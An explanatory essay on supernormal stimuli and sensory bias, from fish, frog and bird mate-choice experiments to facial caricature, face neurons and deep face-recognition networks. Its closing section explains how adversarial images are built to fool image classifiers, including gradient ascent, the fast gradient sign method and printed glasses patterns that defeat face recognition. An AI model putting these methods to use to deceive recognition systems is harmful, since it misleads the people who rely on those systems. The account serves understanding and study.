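Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a sword. Basolo defines it as a long extension with black stripes and colour between them, which excludes the short, colourless protrusion that some males have on the tail fin. Wiens and Morris also argued for excluding the protrusion, because the females in the preference tests had favoured a coloured extension. Kang and colleagues, who describe this dispute, looked for the history with the fewest changes under several definitions. Some definitions left it uncertain whether the ancestor had a sword, but none favoured an ancestor without one.

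Basolo responded by testing *Priapella*, a closely related genus in which no species has a sword. Of 14 females, 13 preferred males with artificial swords. In a further test, she showed each of 12 females a single male with a sword between about 24 and 38 mm long. Females spent more time in courtship when the sword was longer. The *Priapella* result does not depend on how the species within *Xiphophorus* are related. Kang and colleagues, whose tree undermined the argument from platyfish, agree that it supports the idea that the preference came before the sword.

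The case is still less secure than it looks, because Basolo (2002), in *Female discrimination against sworded males in a poeciliid fish*, found that females of *Heterandria bimaculata*, another species without swords, preferred males without them. Kang and colleagues cite their own unpublished tree, in which *Heterandria* and *Priapella* are the closest relatives of *Xiphophorus*. If *Heterandria* branched off before the other two separated, its females' dislike of swords doesn't weaken the case. If it is closer to either of them, the common ancestor of all three may have had the preference and *Heterandria* lost it, or *Priapella* and *Xiphophorus* may have acquired it independently.

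Evidence from more distant relatives suggests that the preference is older. Ord (2026), in *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation*, describes an experiment with two species of molly, a fish without a sword. The females preferred videos of their own species' males with a digitally added sword. An old preference that *Heterandria* later lost would explain all these results with fewer evolutionary changes than several separate origins. But *Transcriptomics of two evolutionary novelties* reports that even in *Xiphophorus*, females of some species do not prefer swords. Preferences therefore do come and go, and counting changes is a less reliable way to infer their history when changes are common.

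### What the females were looking for

Females that had never encountered a sword may have been responding to apparent body size. Rosenthal and Evans (1998), in *Female preference for swords in Xiphophorus helleri*, concluded that green swordtail females prefer swords because they make a male look larger. Ord accepts this and argues that males evolved swords to look larger because physical limits make it difficult to grow a larger body. In his account, male sailfin mollies achieve the same effect with an enlarged back fin, and male mosquitofish with a large mating organ.

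On this reading, the bias for swords is a by-product of a preference for large mates, and that preference may well have been beneficial. This would also explain why related fish have such different ornaments. A general preference for size doesn't determine which part of the body grows, so that may depend on which variations happen to arise.

But Rosenthal and Evans tested swordtails, whose preferences may have changed since swords evolved. *Priapella* females are better evidence of how the preference began. Basolo (1998), in *Evolutionary change in a receiver bias*, compared females of both groups and found that only the swordtails also preferred larger bodies. *Priapella* females responded more to increases in sword length than in body size. She concluded that an old bias for large bodies could not by itself explain the *Priapella* preference for swords, and that the bias for swords had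 changed in at least one of the two lineages. Ord treats the size explanation as confirmed, which goes further than Basolo's results allow.

### Chucks added to another frog's call

Male túngara frogs call with a whine and can add one or more short notes called chucks. Females prefer calls with chucks. Michael Ryan and Stanley Rand added three túngara chucks to the call of a related species, then named *Physalaemus coloradorum*, whose males only whine. Females of that species preferred the altered call to the normal one. Ryan and Rand concluded that the preference dated back to a common ancestor, and that túngara males later evolved chucks that exploited it.

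They also had a possible mechanism. According to Basolo, one hearing organ in both species is most sensitive at about 2,200 hertz, and the túngara frog's chuck contains sound near that pitch. In 1996 she considered this the only case in which anyone had traced such a bias to a particular sense organ.

Male quality could also explain the preference in túngara frogs. *The mystery of language evolution* points out that larger males fertilise more eggs, so females benefit from choosing them, and that chucks attract bats that eat frogs. The result for *P. coloradorum* was important because a benefit to túngara females today would not explain why females of a species without chucks like them.

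Ron repeated the test on frogs from the same population in Ecuador. He placed each female between two loudspeakers, 80 cm from each, and waited for her to come within 10 cm of one. One speaker played the normal call of her species and the other played the same call with a single túngara chuck added. He tested two more species in the same way and included other researchers' published results. All these frogs except *Physalaemus enesefae* now belong to the genus *Engystomops*.

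| Species or population | Do males produce chucks? | Females choosing the chuck |
|---|---|---|
| *E. pustulosus* (túngara frog) | Yes | 3,135 of 3,662 (86%) |
| *E. petersi*, Yasuní | Yes | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| *E. petersi*, Puyo | No | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| *E. petersi*, La Selva | No | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| *E. coloradorum* (formerly *P. coloradorum*) | No | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| *P. enesefae* | No | 12 of 27 (44%) |
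| *E.* sp. D (no formal name yet) | No | 6 of 19 (32%) |
| *E. randi* | No | 5 of 19 (26%) |

Only females whose own males produce chucks had a statistically reliable preference for them. *E. randi* females reliably preferred the plain call. Ron mapped these results onto a new DNA tree and found that chucks and the preference for them had appeared in the same part of the tree, each probably more than once. He concluded that the two had evolved together, as Fisher's process or selection for quality would predict.

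The table also gives some reason for doubt. Ron counted a population as having the preference only if its result was statistically significant, and most of his samples were small. If 65% of the females in a species preferred the chuck, a test of 20 females would detect the preference only about a quarter of the time. In the two *E. petersi* populations without chucks, 26 of 40 females chose the chuck, a split that chance would produce about 8% of the time. These populations are closely related to the frogs that have chucks, so a weak older preference would be most likely to survive in them. Ron acknowledges that his small samples could have missed real preferences.

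His second reconstruction avoids the problem by using the percentages themselves. It estimates that 53% of females in the ancestor of the whole genus would have chosen the chuck, which is effectively no preference. For the later ancestor of the túngara frog and *E. petersi*, the estimate is 81%. The preference could therefore have come before the chuck within this smaller group, but only if that ancestor's males had no chucks, which is uncertain.

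Ron thinks that Ryan and Rand got a different result because they added three chucks. Three chucks almost doubled the energy of the *E. coloradorum* call, while one raised it by 29%, and frogs generally prefer more energetic calls. This is a good objection to the claim that the females had a special liking for chucks, but a weaker one to pre-existing bias, because a general preference for more sound is also a receiver bias, and probably an old one. A male could have exploited it by adding enough sound of any kind to his call.

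Ron reran his evolutionary-tree analysis with Ryan and Rand's result in place of his own and still found no support for a preference in the ancestor of the genus, so the choice between one chuck and three did not change that finding. But he had preference data for only about half the species. When he filled in the missing species at random, it became uncertain in all 20 attempts whether the ancestor had the preference.

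His measurements cast more doubt on the proposed mechanism. Calls with chucks did not contain a larger share of sound in the range that stimulates the high-frequency hearing organ, and call and ear matched most closely in two species without chucks. *E. randi* females also rejected a call that should have stimulated their ears more, so a frog's preference depends on how its brain processes the sound as well as on how strongly the sound stimulates the ear.

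### Crests and egg-spots

Least auklets, small seabirds of the North Pacific, have no crest, but the closely related crested auklet has a tuft of feathers that curls forward from its forehead. In 1998 Ian Jones and Fiona Hunter reported that least auklets courted lifelike models of their own species more when the models had artificial crests.

The difficulties are similar to those with the platyfish. Another close relative, the whiskered auklet, also has a crest, so the ancestor of all three may have had one that least auklets lost. Least auklets often nest in the same colonies as crested auklets, so the birds tested had probably seen crests before. Testing birds that had grown up away from other species would remove the second difficulty.

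Males in the largest group of cichlid fish have round spots on the anal fin that look like eggs. *Pseudocrenilabrus multicolor* belongs to an early branch of this group and has no egg-spots, probably because its ancestors never had them. *A Sensory Bias Has Triggered the Evolution of Egg-Spots in Cichlid Fishes* reports that females of this species preferred an animated photograph of a male with one egg-spot to the same photograph without it, although the spot covered less than 1% of his side. The spot was too small to make him look noticeably bigger, so a general preference for larger males can't explain this result.

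### Sensory traps

Field experiments in the same cichlid study pointed to a general attraction to yellow, orange and red dots. If this attraction first evolved for finding food or eggs, the spot on a male's fin would be a sensory trap, a signal that draws a response evolved for something else. The term comes from the evolutionary biologist Mary Jane West-Eberhard, who proposed in 1984 that signallers could exploit such responses. Male water mites, for example, attract hunting females by trembling their legs in a way that resembles the vibrations of prey.

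A sensory trap that mimics food depends on resemblance, so a male who exaggerates the signal too far will stop looking like food and lose the benefit. If females instead have a general preference for exaggeration, as *Priapella* females seem to have for long swords, larger versions of the feature should keep attracting them, at least up to a point. Hunger should also strengthen a female's response to a signal that resembles food, but there is no obvious reason for it to affect her response to a sword.

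*The evolution of preference strength under sensory bias* distinguishes biases that selection favoured in another context, such as feeding, from hidden preferences. Sensory traps rely on the first kind, while Enquist and Arak's explanation relies on the second. Finding that a preference is older than an ornament is therefore not enough to support their explanation, because the preference may already have been useful in another context.

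A sensory trap can also change over time. In some goodeids, a family of Mexican freshwater fish, males have a yellow band at the end of the tail that resembles the prey females eat. In species with the most conspicuous bands, females are less likely to respond to the band as food but find it just as attractive in a mate. A female that bites a male's tail gets no food, so selection could have reduced the feeding response without weakening the mating preference. Females may now benefit from that preference if only well-fed males can produce a bright band.

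### Preferences learned from parents

Phylogenetic tests can't show when a preference began if each generation learns it afresh. Male zebra finches, for example, learned to prefer their mother's beak colour in a 2006 experiment by ten Cate, Verzijden and Etman. According to the University of Maryland's summary, they painted the parents' beaks with nail polish, so that some males grew up with an orange-beaked mother and a red-beaked father, and others with the reverse.

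Both groups sang most to females with a purer version of their mother's colour. An inborn liking for red or orange would have favoured the same beaks in both groups, so it can't explain the result. The males had apparently learned to treat their mother's colour as S+ and their father's as S−. Swapping the parents' colours moved the preference to the other end of the scale, as peak shift predicts.

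The University of Maryland's summary suggests that this could exaggerate an ornament over many generations, because each generation would prefer a more extreme version of its parents. Differences in beak colour would have to be partly inherited, whereas the experiment created them with nail polish. The preferred birds would also have to leave more offspring, but the experiment measured song rather than offspring. The process would probably slow as the sexes diverged in colour, because peak shift generally shrinks as S+ and S− separate.

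This kind of learning requires the parents to differ already. A young platyfish has no sworded parent, so its experience provides no S+ or S− for swords. Peak shift could have helped lengthen swords once some males had them, but it can't easily explain why females favoured the first sword. The same is true of the auklet's crest and the cichlid's first egg-spot.

In Scientific American's *Extreme Function*, V. S. Ramachandran suggests that giraffes evolved long necks because they had to recognise one another among shorter-necked animals such as okapi, and so came to prefer mates with exaggerated necks. He offers no experiment, and long necks are obviously useful for feeding. His idea would be easier to test in okapi, the giraffe's closest living relative. If peak shift shaped the preferences of both species, an okapi that had to avoid mating with giraffes should prefer a mate with a slightly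 shorter neck than normal, whereas a pre-existing bias for long necks would make it prefer a longer one.

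## Caricatures, face recognition and art

Ramachandran's favourite human example of peak shift is the political caricature. In Scientific American he describes a cartoonist who works out how Richard Nixon's face differs from the average man's, then enlarges the eyebrows, nose and jowls until the drawing looks "more like Nixon than Nixon himself". If he is right, a caricature is a supernormal stimulus for human face recognition. Psychologists can test this using caricatures that a computer draws by formula.

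### The formula

To caricature a face, measure how far it departs from an average face and multiply the difference:

new face = average + *k* × (face − average)

A *k* of 1 leaves the face unchanged, a *k* above 1 produces a caricature, and a *k* between 0 and 1 produces an anticaricature, which is closer to the average face.

Suppose the average distance between people's pupils is 62 mm and one man's is 66 mm. With *k* = 1.5, his caricature has pupils 62 + 1.5 × 4 = 68 mm apart. With *k* = 0.5, his anticaricature has them 64 mm apart. If another man's pupils are 60 mm apart, a caricature with *k* = 1.5 moves them closer together, to 59 mm. The direction of the exaggeration therefore depends on the face, whereas the Groningen gulls preferred larger eggs in general.

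In the early 1980s, Susan Brennan wrote a program that caricatures a whole face by exaggerating how it differs from an average face of the same sex. The program stores the face as 169 points joined into 37 lines, aligns its pupils with those of the average face, and moves every point away from its counterpart on the average face, so nobody has to decide beforehand which features are distinctive.

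### Naming colleagues from line drawings

In *Identification and Ratings of Caricatures*, Rhodes, Brennan and Carey (1987) used the program to draw 18 members of Stanford's psychology department. They asked 20 graduate students who knew these people to name the faces. Each student saw six faces as caricatures, six as accurate drawings and six as anticaricatures, and had up to a minute for each.

| Drawing | *k* | Correctly named | Average time when correct |
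|---|---|---|---|
| Caricature | 1.5 | 33% | 3.2 seconds |
| Accurate | 1 | 38% | 6.4 seconds |
| Anticaricature | 0.5 | 27% | 12.3 seconds |

Students named the caricatures twice as fast as the accurate drawings, but the differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. The times are less reliable than they seem because each student named only about two faces correctly in each condition.

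The students then saw seven drawings of each person, with *k* from 0.25 to 1.75, and chose the best likeness. The average *k* they chose was about 1.16, though no drawing had exactly that value. For the man with pupils 66 mm apart, a *k* of 1.16 would widen the gap by about 0.6 mm. When students rated the drawings instead, they gave the accurate one and the mildest caricature about the same score. Rhodes and colleagues suggest that people judging a likeness also care about realism, which strong caricatures lack. In some of the study's strong caricatures, an eye could end up above its eyebrow.

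The caricatures lost their advantage when viewers didn't know the people drawn. Twenty undergraduates compared the drawings with photographs, either side by side or from memory after a minute's viewing. They rated the accurate drawings highest, at 4.1 out of 7, and the mild caricatures lowest, at 3.3.

This experiment compared the caricature only with another drawing, not with a real face, so it has the same gap as many of the animal experiments. Rhodes and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people recognised 90% of famous faces from photographs and 23% from simple outlines. A caricature could therefore do better than an accurate outline and still do much worse than a real face.

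### What happens with photographs

Benson and Perrett (1991), in *Perception and recognition of photographic quality facial caricatures*, applied Brennan's method to photographs of seven famous people, shifting the features by 16, 32 or 48% and distorting the image to match. Later results with photographs are mixed. Rhodes, Byatt and colleagues (1997), in *Facial Distinctiveness and the Power of Caricatures*, ran experiments with drawings and with photographs. They found that people named caricatures more accurately than anticaricatures and at least as accurately as undistorted images, which doesn't establish an advantage over the undistorted image. Anderson and Livingstone (2024), in *The effect of caricaturing on the esthetic appeal of familiar faces*, cite work in which caricaturing helped people recognise line drawings but not photographs.

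Researchers also disagree about likeness. *Memory of personally familiar faces* (2019) describes some studies in which people chose caricatures as the best likeness of someone they knew, and others in which the results favoured anticaricatures. In *The Caricaturing and Prototype Effect on Famous Face Identification*, people judged unaltered photographs to be better likenesses than caricatures exaggerated by 30 or 60%. Such large steps could easily miss an optimum near 16%.

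One plausible reason for the weaker effect is that photographs include skin tone, shading and hair colour, which line drawings leave out, and most experimenters exaggerate only the shape. According to *Enhancing socio-emotional communication and quality of life in young cochlear implant recipients* (2022), people are extremely poor at recognising familiar faces from shape alone, and exaggerating colouring and shading helps them more with newly learned faces.

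Caricaturing can still be useful when an image is poor. *Caricaturing faces to improve identity recognition in low vision simulations* (2018) reports that caricaturing made different people's faces look less alike in images blurred to imitate macular degeneration and in coarse patterns of dots imitating a bionic eye. It also worked on sharp images. But the viewers rated how different two faces looked, which is easier than remembering who someone is.

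### Three accounts of the advantage

Psychologists often describe faces as points in a "face space", where each dimension is a measurement and similar faces lie close together. The average face is at the centre, and most faces cluster around it.

In average-based coding, the brain represents a face by its difference from the average face. *Multi-Domain Norm-referenced Encoding Enables Data Efficient Transfer Learning of Facial Expression Recognition* (2023) writes this as *d* = *s* − *r*, where *s* is the face and *r* the average. The direction of *d* gives the person's identity, and its length gives how distinctive the face is. A caricature increases the length without changing the direction, so it strengthens the same signal.

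In example-based coding, the brain stores each known face as it is, and the average has no special role. A caricature matches the stored face less well than an accurate picture does, but it matches other people's faces even less. Suppose that the man with pupils 66 mm apart has a look-alike whose pupils are 64 mm apart, and that the match to a stored face falls off along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 mm.

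| Picture | Pupils apart | Match to the man | Match to the look-alike | The man's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticaricature | 64 mm | 0.61 | 1.00 | 38% |
| Accurate | 66 mm | 1.00 | 0.61 | 62% |
| Caricature | 68 mm | 0.61 | 0.14 | 82% |

If recognition depends on how well a picture matches a man's face relative to other known faces, a caricature is easier to recognise than an accurate picture, even though it looks less like him. The exaggeration moves it into a less crowded part of face space, where fewer other faces resemble it.

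Peak shift also depends on past learning. Someone who has had to tell the man from his look-alike has learned the man's face as S+ and the look-alike's as S−. In Spence's model, subtracting the bell curve for S− from the one for S+ puts the strongest response at about 67.1 mm. Anderson and Livingstone cite evidence that peak shift occurs when people learn to recognise altered faces.

The average-based and example-based accounts are hard to separate because most of a person's look-alikes are closer to the average face than that person is. Moving a face away from the average therefore usually moves it away from its look-alikes too. For instance, *Coding spatial variations in faces and simple shapes* (1998) treats better memory for unusual faces as evidence for average-based coding. But an unusual face also has fewer look-alikes, so an example-based system would remember it better too.

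Rhodes and colleagues thought that people's memories of a face become exaggerated as they get to know it, which would explain why only acquaintances preferred caricatures. They admit that their second experiment wasn't designed to test this. It asked strangers to match drawings with a photograph rather than recognise anyone, and matching needs no long-term memory.

Peak shift also needs experience, so it predicts no caricature advantage for strangers. But Terrace's pigeons lost their peak shift after 60 sessions, and the students had presumably seen their colleagues far more often. If peak shift fades in the same way with faces, it is a poor explanation for an advantage that appears with people we know well.

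A direct test would teach people new faces that each lie between the average face and a look-alike. If the man's only look-alike had pupils 68 mm apart, moving his own to 68 mm would reduce his share from 62% to 38%. Average-based coding predicts that the caricature would still help, while crowding and peak shift predict that an anticaricature would do better. To separate crowding from peak shift, the experimenter could train one group to tell the two men apart and let another group see both men without having to distinguish them. Crowding should affect both groups, but peak shift should affect only the trained group.

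Aftereffects give some independent support to average-based coding. Looking at one face for a while changes how the next one appears. According to Elson, Schluppeck and Johnston (2023), in *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex*, the effect does not carry over to faces that lie in a different direction from the average. This is easier to explain if the visual system measures faces by how they differ from the average.

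### Neurons that respond to faces

Recordings from single neurons can distinguish average-based from example-based coding more directly. A neuron tuned to one stored face should fire most for that face and less for its caricature, whereas a neuron that responds to how much a face differs from the average should fire more for the caricature.

Giese and Leopold (2005) built a model of each kind and compared them with recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a region that processes objects and faces. The average-based model fitted the recordings better. According to Elson and colleagues, Leopold and colleagues reported in 2006 that responses were lowest for the average face and rose with distance from it in any direction, a V-shaped pattern. The faces in that study included moderate caricatures.

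In *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009) recorded from an area of the macaque brain where almost every neuron responds more strongly to faces than to other objects. Most of the neurons that responded to the geometry of a feature had ramp-shaped tuning, meaning their firing rate rose or fell steadily as the feature's size changed. The tuning was strongest when the feature belonged to a whole, upright face.

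Chang and Tsao later found a similar rule for combinations of features. As Elson and colleagues describe it, each neuron has a preferred direction in face space, and its firing rises almost linearly as a face moves in that direction. The neuron fires less for faces on the opposite side of the average than for the average face itself. Changes at right angles to the preferred direction don't affect its firing.

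This is a sum of products, like the overlap in Ghirlanda and Enquist's model, except that it measures features relative to the average face. Suppose a neuron weights pupil distance by 0.6 and nose length by −0.8. For a man whose pupils are 4 mm further apart than average and whose nose is 2 mm shorter, the result is 0.6 × 4 + (−0.8) × (−2) = 4. A caricature with *k* = 1.5 raises it to 6. Moving the pupils another 4 mm apart in the original face and lengthening the nose by 3 mm leaves the result at 4, because the two changes cancel out.

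A second neuron with the opposite weights would go from −4 to −6, so the same caricature would make it fire less. Exaggeration makes the pattern across such neurons more extreme without necessarily raising their total firing. The V-shaped pattern would raise the total, but Elson and colleagues describe newer recordings in which the same neurons show both patterns. The ramp comes first, and the V appears about 100 milliseconds later because the neurons reduce their firing to average faces. On this evidence, some of the caricature's advantage comes from that reduced response to average faces.

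It is less clear how far the responses keep rising. Elson and colleagues report that they rose almost linearly in the monkey studies, which used few extreme distortions. Results in humans conflict: in one study, aftereffects kept growing with eye and mouth height beyond the natural range, while in another they grew only up to the limit of natural faces, then fell slightly and levelled off.

Elson and colleagues first asked people to mark the point at which an increasingly distorted face stopped looking natural. They then scanned the brains of nine volunteers as they viewed faces ranging from just inside that boundary to six standard deviations beyond it. As the distortion increased, the average response did not consistently rise in face-selective areas, but it did rise in object-selective areas. The pattern of activity in one face-selective area also became more consistent.

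Individual neurons could still respond strongly even though the average response is flat, because a scan combines the activity of huge numbers of cells, and rising responses in some would cancel falling responses in others. But the brain may also process a caricature this extreme partly as an object, responding to edges and contrasts that have little to do with identity. It would help to record from single neurons while varying only a face's distance from the average face, and to run experiments with images synthesized to drive those neurons.

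### Caricatures in face-recognition networks

Older face-recognition programs could not handle artists' caricatures, according to *A Survey on Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (2014). Deep networks, which have many layers of simulated neurons and learn from large collections of photographs, are good at recognizing faces in milder caricatures generated by formula.

Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, tested a network trained on 5.7 million photographs of about 58,000 people. They took laser scans of 140 heads that were not in the training data, made versions with *k* from 0.25 to 1.25, and rendered each from five angles under two kinds of lighting. The score below is the probability that the network rates two images of the same person as more similar than two images of different people of the same sex, so 0.5 is chance and 1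 is perfect.

| *k* | Main network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.735 | 0.673 |
| 0.50 | 0.979 | 0.911 |
| 0.75 | 0.999 | 0.983 |
| 1 (accurate) | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 1.25 (caricature) | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Caricatures moved different people further apart in the network's face space, while images of the same person stayed about as close together. This resembles the example-based account, in which exaggeration reduces crowding. But most of the improvement came from restoring identity information that the anticaricatures had removed. The main network was already at its limit for undistorted faces, and the second network gained only 0.002 from exaggerating them.

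Rhodes and colleagues also used a different task. Their students had to match a caricature to their memory of an ordinary face, whereas the scores in the table compare images made with the same *k*. The study by Hill and colleagues also compared caricatures with accurate images, and the network treated them as nearly equivalent. To show a human-like advantage, Hill and colleagues would need to find that the network matches a caricature to an accurate image of the same person, among images of other people, better than it matches another accurate image.

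A network's success with faces doesn't mean that it represents them as people do. *Varying sex and identity of faces affects face categorization* (2023), which used caricatures with *k* = 1.4, found that such changes affected people and computational models differently. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) compared six networks with 864 people's judgements of how different the two faces in a pair looked. The networks had the same design but different training. Some learned to identify faces, one to classify objects, and one to work out the shape, pose and lighting behind an image.

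All six networks predicted the human judgements about equally well when the faces were computer-generated, seen from the front and chosen at random. Guo and colleagues therefore created pairs of faces on which the networks disagreed, and on these the networks differed clearly in accuracy. The network trained to recover shape and lighting did much better than two others trained on the same synthetic faces. None of the six fully explained the human judgements, and they fell further short on the created pairs than on the random ones.

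They did not test caricatures, but they found that networks that respond alike to ordinary faces can respond differently to selected ones, just as Phelps and Ryan's networks responded alike to the túngara frog's call and differently to new calls. A caricature effect in one network may therefore depend on how that network was trained. Running the same caricatures through all six networks would show which kinds of training produce the effect.

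### Whether art is caricature

In 1999 Ramachandran and William Hirstein proposed that "all art is caricature". As Anderson and Livingstone summarize it, an artist captures what distinguishes a subject and exaggerates it. The artwork then produces a stronger response than the subject does, both in the brain areas that respond to those features and in the viewer's emotions.

The idea best explains how a distorted picture can look so much like its subject. The students Rhodes and colleagues tested preferred a slight exaggeration, and face neurons respond to departures from the average. The idea could also apply beyond portraits, since an artist can exaggerate a posture or a colour as easily as a nose. Ramachandran proposes a separate "gull chick principle" for cases where no obvious feature is exaggerated but an odd stimulus happens to suit the brain's wiring, as he thinks the striped rod does.

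But a face that is easier to recognize is not necessarily more beautiful. Anderson and Livingstone altered photographs of 20 celebrities, with *k* from 0.55 to 1.45, and asked 36 people which of two versions was the more appealing portrayal of the person. Appeal fell steadily as caricaturing increased. People chose a caricature with *k* = 1.3 over the original only 31% of the time, and knowing the celebrity well made no difference. They also rated the caricatures less artistic.

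Implausibility doesn't easily explain the result, because for most of the celebrities people judged that faces up to about *k* = 1.45 could exist. Still, people compare a photograph with reality in a way that they don't compare a painting, and an artist chooses what to exaggerate instead of stretching everything equally. Anderson and Livingstone accept that paintings might give a different result. Their experiment counts against the claim that exaggeration makes any picture of a face more appealing.

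They also tested for peak shift itself by training people to pick a rectangle of one shape and reject a slightly different one. The rectangles were much like those in Ramachandran's favourite example, in which a rat learns to choose a rectangle over a square and then prefers a longer rectangle. The average shift was only 0.2 of a step on an 11-step scale, too small to distinguish from zero, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people who are more prone to peak shift also like caricatures more.

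Portraits pose another problem for the theory. Anderson and Livingstone cite a study in which portraits tended to have rounder eyes and a less rounded lower face than real people. A caricaturist would exaggerate each sitter's own features, so narrow eyes would become narrower. Portraitists who alter every sitter in the same way seem to be following an ideal of beauty. That ideal could still be a supernormal stimulus, but following it doesn't exaggerate what is distinctive about the sitter.

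The theory is hard to test on most art because nobody has specified the S−. For a portrait, the S− could be the average face or the faces of people the sitter resembles. For a landscape or an abstract painting, a supporter can pick an S− that fits after seeing which way the artist departed from nature, so no painting could count against the theory.

An experiment could supply the S−. Three groups would learn to recognise one potter's vases, which have necks 5 cm wide. The first group would have to tell them from a rival's vases with 6 cm necks, the second from a rival's with 4 cm necks, and the third would see no rival's vases. Everyone would then view a range of vases and choose the most typical of the potter and, separately, the most beautiful. Peak shift predicts that the first group will favour necks narrower than 5 cm and the second will favour wider ones. If only the judgements of typicality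 shift, peak shift can explain why a caricature is a good likeness, but not why people find it attractive.

Existing portraits could provide a second test. Rhodes and colleagues expected people to have different average faces in mind for different populations. If so, the theory predicts that two groups of viewers used to different faces will prefer different exaggerations of the same sitter. A researcher could calculate both exaggerations from photographs before showing anyone a picture.

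## The case that adversarial inputs exploit the same weakness

A caricature program changes a face in a direction that its programmer chose beforehand, away from the average face. A programmer can instead use a trained classifier's scores to choose how to change an image. If the program keeps every change that raises the score for "frog", the resulting image may score higher than any photograph of a frog, although a person sees only coloured noise.

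Training corrects a classifier's mistakes on a limited set of images, but the classifier must still respond to images outside it, just as a plover must respond to a white egg. The real object is unlikely to draw the strongest possible response, so a search outside the training range has a good chance of finding an input that draws a stronger one. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) compares adversarial inputs with human visual illusions on similar grounds. Illusions often exploit processes that normally make perception more accurate but fail on unnatural inputs.

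The methods for constructing adversarial inputs also resemble some animal experiments, because both use the receiver's responses to decide what to build next. The Groningen group built its most attractive dummy egg from the features that gulls had favoured, and Jansson and Enquist's computer exaggerated the signals that chickens pecked.

### Unrestricted images and altered photographs

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, distinguishes two kinds of adversarial input. A perturbed image is a real photograph with slight changes. In the best-known example, changes too small to see made a network label a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence. A "rubbish" image can be any pattern that looks like nonsense to a person but still gets a confident label from a network.

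Buckner groups rubbish images with the meaningless patches that people add to ordinary objects. When a 40-year-old man wore glasses printed with one such pattern, a face-recognition network identified him as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time.

Unrestricted images match supernormal stimuli more closely than perturbed images do, although perturbed images are better known and some definitions include only them. Wiyatno and colleagues, for example, require an adversarial example to resemble a valid input to a human. The white egg and the striped rod differ visibly from the natural object and draw a stronger response than it does. The altered panda is more like a real egg that a bird treats as a pebble after a change the experimenter can't see, and none of the classic animal cases resembles that.

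To meet the strict test for a supernormal stimulus, a constructed image must score higher than real examples of the class, not just receive the wrong label.

### Gradient ascent on the input

Most constructions use gradient ascent, which works like this:

1. Start with random noise or a photograph.
2. Calculate how much the chosen score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. These slopes together make up the gradient.
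3. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the score.
4. Recalculate the slopes and repeat.

Suppose an image has two pixels, and the score rises by 3 for each unit of brightness in the first and falls by 1 for each unit in the second. With a step size of 0.1, the first pixel gains 0.3 and the second loses 0.1, so the score rises by 3 × 0.3 + (−1) × (−0.1) = 1. Training a network uses the same kind of calculation, but it adjusts the network's weights instead of the image.

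The target can be a class score or the activity of a single unit inside the network. Researchers call the second version activation maximization. *Characterization of deep neural network features by decodability from human brain activity* used it to turn a random image into a "preferred image" for individual units in each layer.

Sometimes random noise can fool a network without any search for a misleading input. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested a network trained on handwritten digits with 10,000 images of noise. It classified 98% of them as some digit with more than 50% confidence, and its average confidence in these cases was 93%. A network trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object did almost as badly.

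The mistakes were spread very unevenly across the labels. The label 5 accounted for 45% of the digit network's mistakes on noise images, and the label 8 for none. Frogs accounted for half of the other network's mistakes, and aeroplanes for none. This looks like a hidden preference, since nobody trained either network to respond to noise, but it may not be arbitrary. A photograph of a frog among leaves probably has more in common with noise than one of an aeroplane against the sky.

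Starting from noise, a single gradient step produced the intended label 75% of the time on average across the ten kinds of object. It worked every time for frogs and trucks, but only 25% of the time for aeroplanes.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed the linear account of why perturbed images fool classifiers. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a positive or negative weight, with an average size of 0.1, and adds up the results. If every input with a positive weight rises by 0.01 and every input with a negative weight falls by 0.01, each change adds about 0.001 to the score, and together they add 1.

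In general, if *ε* is the change to each input, *m* the average size of the weights and *n* the number of inputs:

change in score = *ε* × *m* × *n*

The change grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes more than before. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. The table compares the two, assuming that every weight has a size of 0.1.

| Number of inputs | Change in score, worst direction | Typical change, random directions |
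|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.3 |

If the score feeds a logistic unit, adding 1 raises a confidence of 50% to 73%, while adding 100 makes the answer practically certain. A modest-sized colour image has more than 100,000 inputs. A classifier can therefore be almost unaffected by ordinary noise and still fail when someone chooses the direction of every change.

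This resembles the rule of heterogeneous summation for key stimuli. Ross-Smith added the effects of four features of a striped rod, while an image classifier adds up thousands of pixels, so each pixel's share can be too small for a person to notice.

For a network with several layers, Goodfellow and colleagues use the fast gradient sign method, which calculates the gradient once and moves every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the network's error. They also tried it on a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Changing each pixel by a quarter of its full range raised the error rate to 99%. People can see these changes but can still read the digits.

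*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind this account, that a network's output follows a straight line near any given image. The path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many points where the slope changes, typically more than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that the assumption is false, which is correct if the assumption is taken literally. But a score can climb steadily over many short straight pieces, and the scores that Goodfellow and colleagues plotted consisted of such pieces. The linear account is probably more useful as a rough guide to why small changes accumulate than as an exact formula for deep networks.

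Adding adversarial images to the training set cut one network's error rate on new adversarial images from 89% to 18%, but when it made mistakes, its average confidence was 81%. Training with random noise of the same size made almost no difference, which is consistent with the table, since random changes rarely point in a harmful direction.

### Confidence far from the training data

Many networks are built largely from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn negative inputs into zero and pass on positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score changes linearly with the input. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this leads to arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data.

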